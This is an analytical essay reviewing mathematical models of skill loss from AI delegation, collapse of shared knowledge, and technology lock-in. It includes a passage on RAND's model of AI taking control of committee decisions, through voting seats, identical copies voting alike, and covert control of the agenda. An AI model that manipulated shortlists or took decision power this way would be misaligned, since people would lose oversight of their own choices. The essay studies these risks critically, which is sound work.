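The simulated people tip earlier because the boundary moves while their starting point stays the same. With the standard values and ignoring ε, the saddle lies at a human skill of 0.77 and a delegation of 0.27 when the AI's skill is 0.5. A population that starts with a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.1 has more skill and delegates less, so it is safe. When the AI's skill is 0.85, the saddle lies at 0.94 and 0.09, and the same population is on the side of the boundary where people lose their skill. These positions are only a guide, because the simulations include a setting for the share of tasks AI can do, which is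 missing from the printed equations. Park and colleagues instead attribute the early fall to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary. They also report that without noise, a population that starts at 0.95 and 0.02 keeps nearly all its skill until the AI's skill reaches 1.

So the 0.85 threshold applies to a particular starting population and a particular amount of noise. Park and colleagues then compare it with real AI systems. They divide each system's scores on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts, cap each ratio at 1, and average the results. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57, GPT-4 scores 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scores 0.96. But if the threshold depends on people's existing habits and skill, test scores alone can't show that a society has crossed it. Because of the cap, the measure also can't register that an AI is better than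 the experts.

The evidence behind the equations is about forgetting. Park and colleagues took decay rates from four studies of students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation, each of which supplied one figure for how much skill declined. They also fitted the model's first equation to 102 national mathematics results from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and explained 95% of the variation. Because they supplied delegation from outside the equation, the fit tested only the part of the model that has no threshold. They acknowledge that the decline in scores may have other causes, and write that, until long-term studies test it, the threshold is a "model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

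### Forced practice

If feedback creates the threshold, making people practise whatever their results should weaken it. Park and colleagues tested this at an AI skill of 0.90:

| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| none | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

In the model, one day a week without AI preserves 92% more skill than no rule at all, but people without a rule lose most of their skill, so the higher level is only 0.31, less than a third of full skill. Only the rule requiring 40% of time without AI raises skill above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the minimum for resilience. Each additional tenth of time without AI brings a larger benefit than the last up to 30%, after which the benefit levels off.

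Breakdowns also help preserve skill. Average skill fell lowest, to 0.13, with an AI that never failed, because people had no reason to practise. With an AI that was unavailable a quarter of the time, it ended at 0.35.

### How long relearning takes

The paper's strongest claim is that the loss is practically irreversible. Park and colleagues write that after delegating for a decade, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They reason that someone with no skill learns at a rate of only αε, so recovery should take about 1/(αε). If ε is 0.01 and α is 0.05, that is 2,000 units of time.

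The equation does not support this. If delegation stops completely, p is 0 and the time needed to get from no skill to a skill of s is:

t = ln[(s + ε)/(ε(1 − s))] / [α(1 + ε)]

For s = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/α, or 92 units. The estimate of 2,000 is more than twenty times too long because it uses the initial learning rate throughout. Having some skill makes it easier to acquire more, so at s = 0.1 people learn about ten times as fast as they did at zero.

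Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report recovery times of 77.8 units when ε is 0.01 and 28.0 when it is 0.25. The formula gives nearly the same times, 77.7 and 27.9, if skill starts at 0.01 instead of zero and recovers to half its full level. So the paper gives two incompatible answers for recovery time, and the shorter one follows from its equations.

The claim that a decade of delegation takes centuries to undo doesn't hold either. At the standard rates, complete delegation halves a person's skill in 23 units of time and reduces it from 1 to 0.01 in 154. Whatever length of time a unit stands for, people who began with full skill and delegated everything for ten years would need less than six years of practice to get back to half. Even if ε were only one millionth, recovery from zero would take about three times as long as it does when ε is 0.01. Recovery becomes impossible only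 if ε is exactly zero, which would mean that nobody could teach the skill and nothing remained to learn it from. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, relearning is faster than forgetting when skill is low. With D = 2, a person who delegates everything takes 51 units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and one who delegates nothing takes 5.6 units to return to 0.5.

The main obstacle is that these calculations set delegation to zero, and nothing in the models would do that. In Park and colleagues' second equation, delegation (p) falls only if human skill (s) exceeds the AI's skill (A) by more than (δ/γ)p. Their simulations give δ and γ the same value, so s must be greater than A + p. When everyone delegates everything, p is 1 and no possible level of human skill is high enough. Even if the whole population regained full skill, with an AI skill of 0.9, social pressure would keep them delegating and they would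 lose the skill again. They would begin to cut back by themselves only if they already delegated less than a tenth of their tasks.

People caught in this state could therefore relearn the skill within a reasonable time if something made them stop delegating for long enough. At the accounting firm, the managers did this by removing the program.

### Why leaving is harder than joining

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models AI use when nobody can order people to stop using AI. Each person works either alone or with AI. Working with AI is worth b to everyone, while working alone is worth the person's own skill, which is at most 1. Occasionally, each person looks at someone else and is more likely to copy them if they are doing better. People copy only the way of working, not the skill, so a dependent user who imitates an expert and gives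 up AI has to start with their own eroded skill.

If skills never eroded, everyone would adopt AI when b rose above 1 and drop it when b fell below 1. Erosion leaves the threshold for adopting AI at 1 but lowers the threshold for dropping it. Someone who stops using AI does badly at first, attracts few imitators, and may go back to AI before their skill returns. Independent work spreads only if each such person wins over more than one other before going back. When skills change a fifth as fast as people reconsider whether to use AI, this requires b to fall below 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, b only has to fall below 0.49.

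The speed of forgetting affects how many users it takes to tip a population between these two thresholds, but not the thresholds themselves. When b is 0.6, the tipping level is 71% with slow forgetting and 48% with forgetting four times as fast. This explains irreversibility better than a long recovery time does, because it compares the time people need to relearn with the time they are willing to persist. It also suggests that training for people who give up AI would do more to make a return possible than measures that slow the loss of skill.

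A temporary advantage can lock people in. Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. Every simulated population went back to working mostly alone when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider about once a week, a unit is a week, so extending the period of low prices from 15 weeks to 17 would be enough to make the dependence last.

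These simulations also included a 2% chance that a person who reconsidered would choose at random. With that 2% chance, AI takes over when b passes 0.82 instead of 1, and with a 0.5% chance it takes over at 0.91. This supports the view that Park and colleagues' figure of 0.85 depends considerably on random choices.

In Lambiotte's model, whether a population comes to rely entirely on AI depends partly on who holds the skill, which makes the danger harder to measure. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with no one using it. Populations were more likely to return to working without AI when the people working alone held more of the skill, because a given amount of skill counted about three times as much when they held it as when AI users did. A survey of adoption and average skill at the start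 would have found no difference between these populations.

Some feedback works against dependence. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that work done with AI tends to be similar, so it loses value as more people produce it. In the model, skill erosion creates two stable states only if it outweighs this crowding effect. In one example where it does, a population adopts AI abruptly when its benefit reaches 0.925 of the value of expert work, but abandons it only when the benefit falls to 0.325. If crowding is stronger, AI-assisted and expert work coexist and there is no jump. A loop between reliance and skill is therefore not always enough to produce a threshold. Making AI output more varied weakens the crowding effect and can make adoption harder to reverse.

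Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so its numbers are illustrative. The order of the thresholds is more informative than their exact values.

### Planning ahead

The people in these models never think about the future, but an employer might. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that knows its AI may fail and needs workers who can take over. Keeping workers involved reduces output now but preserves their skill for later. If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled workers the most, since they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. If workers can move to a rival, the firm may instead concentrate on the more skilled, who prefer jobs that build their abilities.

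Foresight can reduce skill loss but does not always prevent it. As the AI becomes more reliable, a firm has less need for a human fallback, as in the simulations with a perfectly reliable AI. Firms also lose part of their investment whenever a trained worker leaves. Singh and colleagues describe another model, by Caosun and Aral, in which a decision-maker foresees the loss of skill and rationally accepts it because the immediate gains are worth more. If the decision-maker is an employer, the workers who lose the skill may not have agreed to the loss.

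### When AI outperforms everyone

These models have a boundary between a high-skill and a low-skill future only while the best humans can outperform the AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an AI with a skill of 1 never does worse than the learner, so delegation never falls. Anyone who delegates at all eventually delegates everything. In Park and colleagues' model, complete dependence is the only stable state once the AI's skill exceeds 1. In Lambiotte's model, even a population of experts adopts AI once it is worth more than expert work.

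Once the AI's capability passes the last threshold, people can lose their skill without crossing any threshold in their own behaviour. Someone who delegates 1% of their tasks eventually loses as much skill as someone who delegates half, but takes longer to do so. The decline may still be slow, because an expert who delegates very little is almost as good as an AI that has just reached the top of the scale, and so has little incentive at first to delegate more.

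This conclusion depends on people delegating whenever the AI does better. The formula for fixed delegation does not contain the AI's skill, so with D = 2, a rule that holds delegation at 30% keeps human skill at 0.54 however good the AI becomes.

Huang and Vishnoi propose three milder remedies, but only one still works when the AI is perfect. The first makes people quicker to cut back on delegation when the AI does worse than they do, which never happens with a perfect AI. The second penalizes AI work that an examiner detects by raising its assessed error from (1 − A)² to 1 − A, where A is the AI's skill. This has no effect when A is 1, because both errors are zero. The third, a fixed penalty on every delegated task, does still work. On their scale of errors, a penalty of 0.04 makes people treat a perfect AI as if its skill were 0.8, which brings back the high-skill state and puts the saddle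 at a delegation of 0.11. Both this penalty and a fixed limit on delegation lead to worse results on the tasks people keep, for as long as the AI stays ahead.

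## Models of shared knowledge and of who decides

The models of skill loss treat a skill as something each person has or lacks. But a doctor's ability to treat a patient also depends on what other doctors have learned, and a skilled committee member can still lose every vote. Other models therefore represent shared knowledge and who can settle a joint decision.

### How good advice can erode shared knowledge

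Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is the same for everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case and is useless without general knowledge. People who work to understand their own case also learn a little about the subject in general, which benefits the community. For example, an engineer who tracks down a rare software bug mainly wants a working system, but a public note about the bug would help many others. AI gives useful advice on the individual case, but that advice replaces effort that would also have produced general knowledge.

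Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge as precision, the inverse of the variance of a prediction's error. A prediction counts as right if its error is at most 1. With precision q, the chance of that is:

G(q) = 2Φ(√q) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. G is 0.68 when q is 1 and 0.95 when q is 4. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares. A person's precision about their own case is:

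Y = s + be + A

In this equation s is what they know at the start, e is their effort, b is how much they learn from each unit of effort, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. In the simplest version, a decision pays 1 if the person is right about both the general facts and the case, and nothing otherwise. Effort costs e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it brought in:

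bG(X)g(Y) = e^(α−1)

Here g is the slope of G. More general knowledge raises the left-hand side, so people try harder. Better advice lowers it because g falls as Y rises, meaning that someone who already has a good answer gains little by improving it.

General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. If E is the effort of the whole community, then:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + cE) + v

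The term cE is the general knowledge that effort produces, and v is the uncertainty that change adds in each period. Nobody considers cE when choosing how hard to work, because one person's contribution to it is negligible.

### When effort falls too fast

To keep X constant, a community needs cE = vX²/(1 − vX). When X is small, this is roughly vX², so a community with half as much general knowledge needs only a quarter of the effort to maintain it. But halving X also cuts the reward for effort to about 71% of what it was. Whether knowledge recovers depends on how strongly people respond to the reward, which the elasticity ε = 1/(α − 1) measures. If ε is 2, effort falls to half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward makes people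 cut their effort by about a third.

Below that line, general knowledge has a single stable level above zero, which more accurate AI lowers gradually, without a threshold. Above the line, zero is also stable. A community that starts below a tipping level loses all its general knowledge even without AI, while one that starts above it can still settle at a high level. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping level rises until they meet and both disappear.

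The following example uses an elasticity of 5 and sets s and v to 1, so X cannot exceed 1. The community is very large, each person's effort is tiny, and general knowledge stays at 0.98 without AI.

| AI accuracy A | General knowledge in the high state | Tipping level | Chance of a right decision in the high state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.00006 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.085 | 42% |
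| 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 34% |
| 0.9 | none | none | none |

Decisions improve until the accuracy of the advice reaches about 0.44 and then get worse, although every individual is right to take the advice. Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 reduces the community's general knowledge by more than a third. The high-knowledge state disappears at about 0.854, so raising accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90 eventually eliminates the community's general knowledge.

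If accuracy jumps from 0 to 0.9, general knowledge halves in about three periods but then declines more and more slowly, taking nearly 60 periods to reach 0.085. Until then, regulators could restore the high-knowledge state by lowering accuracy to 0.8. After that, they would have to lower it further. If they could withdraw the AI completely, they would have more than 10,000 periods to do so, and general knowledge would recover from 0.01 to above 0.9 in about ten periods. As in the office example, crossing the threshold is irreversible only for people who can't remove its cause. This estimate of recovery is optimistic, because in the model each period brings new people who are as able to learn as their predecessors.

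Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that all of this depends on an elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. They expect it to vary between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine gives good answers. They propose estimating the elasticity by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. However, they define it as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, whereas the cutoff of 4 applies to the response of effort to the reward, so their estimate could not be compared directly with 4. Less activity on public forums such as Stack Overflow would fit the model but would not confirm it, since people may be discussing the same problems in private.

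The model's equations hold A fixed, so AI advice stays accurate while people lose the general knowledge that made it useful. Kallel and El Louadi also think the model's most distinctive prediction is that the advice itself will get worse as that knowledge disappears. That may well happen, but it doesn't follow from these equations.

### Pooling knowledge and limiting accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues find that it always helps to pool knowledge better, so that what people learn reaches more of the others, for instance through professional networks or search engines. A larger pool raises the high-knowledge state, lowers the tipping level, and lets the community tolerate more accurate AI, but the returns diminish quickly. In the example, a pool ten times as large raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain from 0.85 to 1.48. For very large pools, each further tenfold increase adds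 about 0.92.

AI might also enlarge the pool, but this prevents the loss of general knowledge only if the effect is strong. With an elasticity of 5, general knowledge still falls to zero as AI improves if each extra unit of accuracy multiplies the size of the pool by less than about twelve. How AI pools knowledge may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In this model, local systems that specialise in a place or topic reliably improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

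The other remedy is for a regulator to make AI advice less accurate by adding random noise. Acemoglu and colleagues work out the best way to do so when the elasticity is above 4. If general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first suppresses the advice entirely until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently caps accuracy at the level that gives the best decisions in the long run. In the example, the cap would be about 0.44. Because they judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, their calculation ignores the welfare people lose by doing without the advice during a moratorium of any finite length.

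Kallel and El Louadi consider a general cap on accuracy politically unrealistic. Developers have no reason to make their products worse, and governments would struggle to define accuracy, let alone verify it in other countries. They think rules for particular professions would be more practical, and better pooling more practical still.

### Experts who keep knowledge alive

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins disputes the assumption of Acemoglu and colleagues' model that everyone is alike. In the model, each generation lives for one period and people learn only to make their own decisions, so general knowledge is always a by-product. Robbins replies that populations also include older people whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. She draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who explains human longevity partly by the help grandmothers give their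 families. In every population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Robbins argues that senior doctors and engineers can play a similar role by maintaining knowledge for others. AI advice on individual cases would not remove their reason to work, she argues, because they were never doing it to improve their own decisions.

In the equation, their contribution is a constant h:

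1/X(next) = 1/(X + cE + h) + v

General knowledge can no longer fall to zero, since h keeps adding to it even if everyone else stops learning. Acemoglu and colleagues had already analysed the same term, but for knowledge that AI itself generates in fields where a computer can check the results, such as games and formal proofs. Kallel and El Louadi give AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as another example of general knowledge produced by AI.

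A small h can remove the low-knowledge state. When accuracy is 0.8 in the example, a constant inflow of just over 0.0005 is enough, compared with the 0.42 per period that the community contributes in its high-knowledge state. A community that has lost nearly all its knowledge then gradually recovers. Robbins is therefore right that the trap depends heavily on there being no such experts. Her objection is weaker once AI has passed the collapse threshold. With an accuracy of 0.9 and an inflow of 0.001, general knowledge settles at about 0.045, and people make the right decision 14% of the time, compared with 46% without AI.

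She also needs h to stay constant, but experienced people start as beginners. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices pick up an expert's unwritten knowledge by doing routine tasks for that expert. Machines can do some of those tasks, and novices can't borrow against their future earnings to pay for training instead. If firms automate the entry-level jobs, fewer novices become experts. Older generations may therefore delay the loss of knowledge for decades but not prevent it, unless someone deliberately trains their successors.

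### Counting who can decide

People may know a great deal and still have no say. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) track who has a say using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

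Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal coalition has, and who those members are. They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. In agenda control, AI influences which options reach the people who decide.

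A committee of five that decides by majority shows how AI enfranchisement works. Any three members can settle a question, so there are always ten minimal coalitions. The table shows who belongs to them as AI systems replace people one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

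When AI members replace people one at a time on a five-member committee that decides by majority, control passes in a single step. With two AI members, the three people can still decide anything if they agree. With three, the AI members can decide anything without a human vote, and the two remaining people need an AI vote to decide anything. The number of all-human trios partly signals the coming change, since it falls from ten to four to one before it reaches zero. The size of a minimal coalition does not, because it stays at three. That size would change if the committee lost people without replacing them, falling from three to two to one as the membership shrank from five to three to one.

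The voting rule affects how abruptly power passes from people to AI. If decisions need four votes out of five, people lose the power to decide alone when AI takes a second seat, but AI gains that power only when it takes a fourth. In between, each side can block the other. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for important decisions, but such a minimum has to suit the voting rule. Under majority rule, for example, requiring two human members on this committee would leave people unable to win or block a vote by themselves.

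In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is not quite the same as AI control. Five people who decide by unanimity also form a single minimal coalition, while a committee of five AI systems that vote independently has ten, none of which includes a person. The number of coalitions therefore means little without knowing who is in them. If the AI members are instead copies of one system and always vote alike, they act as one member with several votes. The committee then reaches the terminal state once copies hold three of the five seats, because they can decide everything even with two people still on it.

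In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive and complicated. None of these follows from the vote count alone. A parliament that appoints the committee and can dismiss any member can undo the third appointment as easily as it made it, but if the committee chooses its own members, that appointment may well be final.

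### Power over the agenda

Control of the agenda can shift power without any change in membership. Suppose all five members are people and must choose between options A, B and C. Two members prefer A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and one prefers C to A and A to B. In pairwise votes, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. An AI system that has no vote but prepares a shortlist of two can secure A by leaving out C, B by leaving out A, or C by leaving out B. In each case, a human majority freely approves the result.

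The AI has this much power here because no option beats both of the others. If one did, the AI could no longer get whatever it wanted, but it could still keep the option that most members would have chosen off the list. Its power would largely disappear if any member could add an option. But members would have to know what was missing, which is why Boudreaux regards agenda control as the hardest of the three routes to notice.

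A count of coalitions misses this shift if it covers only the options that reach the vote, because all ten trios are still made up of humans. The shift shows up if the count covers every option that existed before the shortlist, because no trio of members can bring about an option that isn't on it. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system handles. Control over the agenda, unlike the majority on the committee, can also pass gradually. An AI system might prepare the shortlist for one decision in ten, then two, then three, and each increase would transfer about as much influence as the last.

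### A simulation without recovery

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes a more definite forecast about institutions. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises at the expense of slower and more serious risks. Sahoo argues that governments that rush from crisis to crisis will treat human deliberation as a delay and delegate more to AI, and will lose the expertise they need to challenge it. In the simulation, C is an institution's capacity to make its own decisions and D is the share it delegates:

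C(next) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09u)

The variable u is 1 in years when the institution doesn't use its capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo reports that capacity falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other rates. This happens at every rate tested, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust.

Sahoo's equation assumes that lost capacity never returns. Both terms are losses, so capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise. Even an institution that stopped delegating and used its capacity every day would never regain any. Changing the rates changes when capacity is lost, but it can't test whether the loss is permanent.

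The rates have weak support. For the loss from delegation, Sahoo cites a finding that people's ability to correct AI decisions declines by 10 to 15% a month, but treats it as evidence for a yearly rate of 10 to 15%. A monthly loss of that size would compound to between 72 and 86% a year. For the loss from disuse, Sahoo similarly converts monthly losses of 5 to 20% into a yearly rate of 8 to 12%. One of the papers cited for those monthly losses, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about short-term memory.

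Sahoo also uses the American federal budget as a test, and says that inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. These percentages can't be right, because the federal budget was well over $2 trillion in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. In any case, a budget cut doesn't show that officials have lost the ability to make decisions, let alone that they couldn't regain it.

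The result changes if lost capacity can recover. Suppose an institution always uses the capacity it has, and practice restores up to 8% of its missing capacity each year, in proportion to the share of decisions it still makes itself. Its capacity would settle at half the full level if it delegated half its decisions, and would rise again if it later delegated less.

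## Lock-in among technical standards and infrastructure

Sahoo's simulated institutions cannot recover because the equation has no term for recovery. For real arrangements, historians can check whether people managed to leave. The best-studied cases are technical standards and large engineering systems, several of which have outlasted the reasons people chose them. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether users are stuck with these technologies or have no good reason to switch.

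### How chance can decide a contest

Brian Arthur developed the standard model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable to its users as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from earlier versions. In the following example, a and b are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B.

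| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Initially prefers A | 10 + 0.2a | 8 + 0.2b |
| Initially prefers B | 8 + 0.2a | 10 + 0.2b |

People who initially prefer A choose it until B is 10 adopters ahead, when B's larger following makes up for the initial difference of 2. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead only grows. The same happens in reverse if A gets 10 ahead. (Anyone who would get the same from both follows the majority.)

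Until then, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, and each technology takes over the market half the time. If the lead is k, the next adoption makes it k + 1 or k − 1. The average of (k + 1)² and (k − 1)² is k² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by 1 per adoption on average. The contest ends when the square reaches 100, which takes 100 adoptions on average. Half of all contests end within about 75 adoptions, but one in ten lasts more than 200. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order in which they would arrive, could predict that one technology would take over but not which.

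Weaker feedback prolongs the contest. If each adopter adds 0.1 instead of 0.2, the barriers are at plus and minus 20 and the contest lasts 400 adoptions on average. Both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. They also survive if adoption makes a technology less attractive, as happens with hydroelectric power once companies have used the best dam sites.

Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has lost, but large ones may drive out the winner. In the example, a government that pays each new adopter just enough to choose B when A leads by k would spend 0.2k per adopter on average, since people who prefer B need 2 less than that and people who prefer A need 2 more. Reducing A's lead to 9, where people who prefer B choose it again without payment, would cost about 33 in total from a lead of 20 and about 1,000 from a lead of 100. Even then,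 A would have a 95% chance of winning again. The total cost rises steeply with the lead but is always finite, so a point of no return exists only for a government with a limited budget.

### When lock-in is a mistake

In this example neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also gave another in which people end up with the worse technology. All adopters have the same preferences, and the first would get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted A, and B's rises by 3 for every ten who have adopted B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone after that chooses A too. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if those 90 people had chosen B.

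Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that this result depends on nobody looking ahead and nobody owning B. An owner who knew the payoffs could pay the first adopter 6 to choose B and each later adopter slightly less. The payments could stop after the twentieth adopter, because B would then be worth as much as A was at the start. If B's payoff rises smoothly, the subsidies total 63. With 90 adopters, B is worth 21 more than an A that nobody has adopted, so the owner could recover the subsidies by charging three customers that difference.

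Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when someone happens to part their hair on the left and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people can, or once could, feasibly recognise and reach a better outcome, but do not. They argue that only third-degree path dependence shows that a market has failed. Anyone who alleges such a failure must therefore show that people knew of a better option and could have had it, after counting the costs of switching and of organising the switch.

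Their own test case is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, and the American company RCA began selling VHS only in the summer of 1977. VHS tapes could record for four hours and Betamax tapes for two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States despite Betamax's two-year lead. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert accepts that Betamax was not the better format for consumers but thinks feedback still mattered. Manufacturers and shops backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so, and film rentals later drove Betamax out of the market.

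In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), the economic historian Paul David argues that it is circular to treat the lack of a profitable way out of a standard as evidence that nothing is wrong, because what is profitable for each person, given past choices, may differ from what would be best for everyone. He also asks why critics of the market must prove that the losses are large when its defenders need not prove that they are small. The first point seems right, but the second doesn't help much in judging a particular case, because somebody still has to estimate the loss.

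Liebowitz and Margolis's test assesses whether lock-in is wasteful, not whether it can be reversed. An unforeseeable mistake may be just as hard to undo as one that somebody foresaw. And people who stay because the expense and effort of leaving outweigh the benefit to them are still locked in, even if staying is efficient.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriters because they jammed when the metal letter bars clashed. Remington, an arms maker, took over production in 1873, but the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals sold typewriters whose mechanisms did not need this layout. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell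 over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

David attributes this to touch typing, which spread in the late 1880s and which teachers first adapted to Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the same layout. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because they could change keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change years of habit. Here people's skill kept the standard in place, whereas in the accounting firm people came to depend on the program because they had lost skill.

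Whether keeping QWERTY was a serious mistake depends on how much better the alternatives are. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy's evidence is weak. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Dvorak himself conducted and wrote up the Navy's 1944 study while serving as an officer. It also describes a US government trial of 20 typists, published in 1956, which found no case for switching. Puffert reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the Dvorak layout's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

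A small advantage may not justify the effort of learning a new layout. Someone who types for two hours a day and becomes 5% faster saves just under six minutes a day. If retraining took 100 hours, recovering that time would take more than four years of working days. On this evidence, QWERTY does not meet the test for third-degree path dependence. Experiments with laboratory markets have also given the theory little support. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product.

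Galbraith and Kay go further and deny that QWERTY is a case of path dependence, because its design was deliberate and good. Sholes's layout put letters on neighbouring bars only if they rarely occur together. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would make neighbouring bars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This disproves the story that the layout was arbitrary, but not David's argument. By a historical accident he means a cause unrelated to what matters now, even if it was sensible at the time, as preventing jams was in 1873. Kay himself had concluded in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) that the evidence strongly supported David and Arthur.

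Galbraith and Kay also point out that computer users can now rearrange their keyboards with software, and that few abandon QWERTY. The hardware therefore no longer prevents anyone from switching. People probably stay both because the gain is small and because relearning is tedious, though these facts don't establish either reason. There is no point of no return, since anyone who wants to switch can do so alone.

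### Light-water nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. Light water therefore had a large head start when a civilian market appeared, and was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed likely to dominate instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

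Electricity companies knew little about what nuclear plants would cost when they ordered them. The two American suppliers lost heavily on 14 early plants that they sold at fixed prices, and the low prices led many companies to underestimate the cost of later plants. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) finds that companies had already ordered most of the country's existing plants before there were real figures for building and running the earliest ones. Unlike adopters in Arthur's model, these buyers did not know the current payoff from each technology. Slower ordering would have given them time to find out.

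Some countries chose other reactor designs. Canada developed its own heavy-water design, which survived. According to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France spent 15 years promoting gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores, but the last sale was in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. In the late 1960s Britain chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over the American design. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* notes that critics have called this one of the worst decisions a British government ever made.

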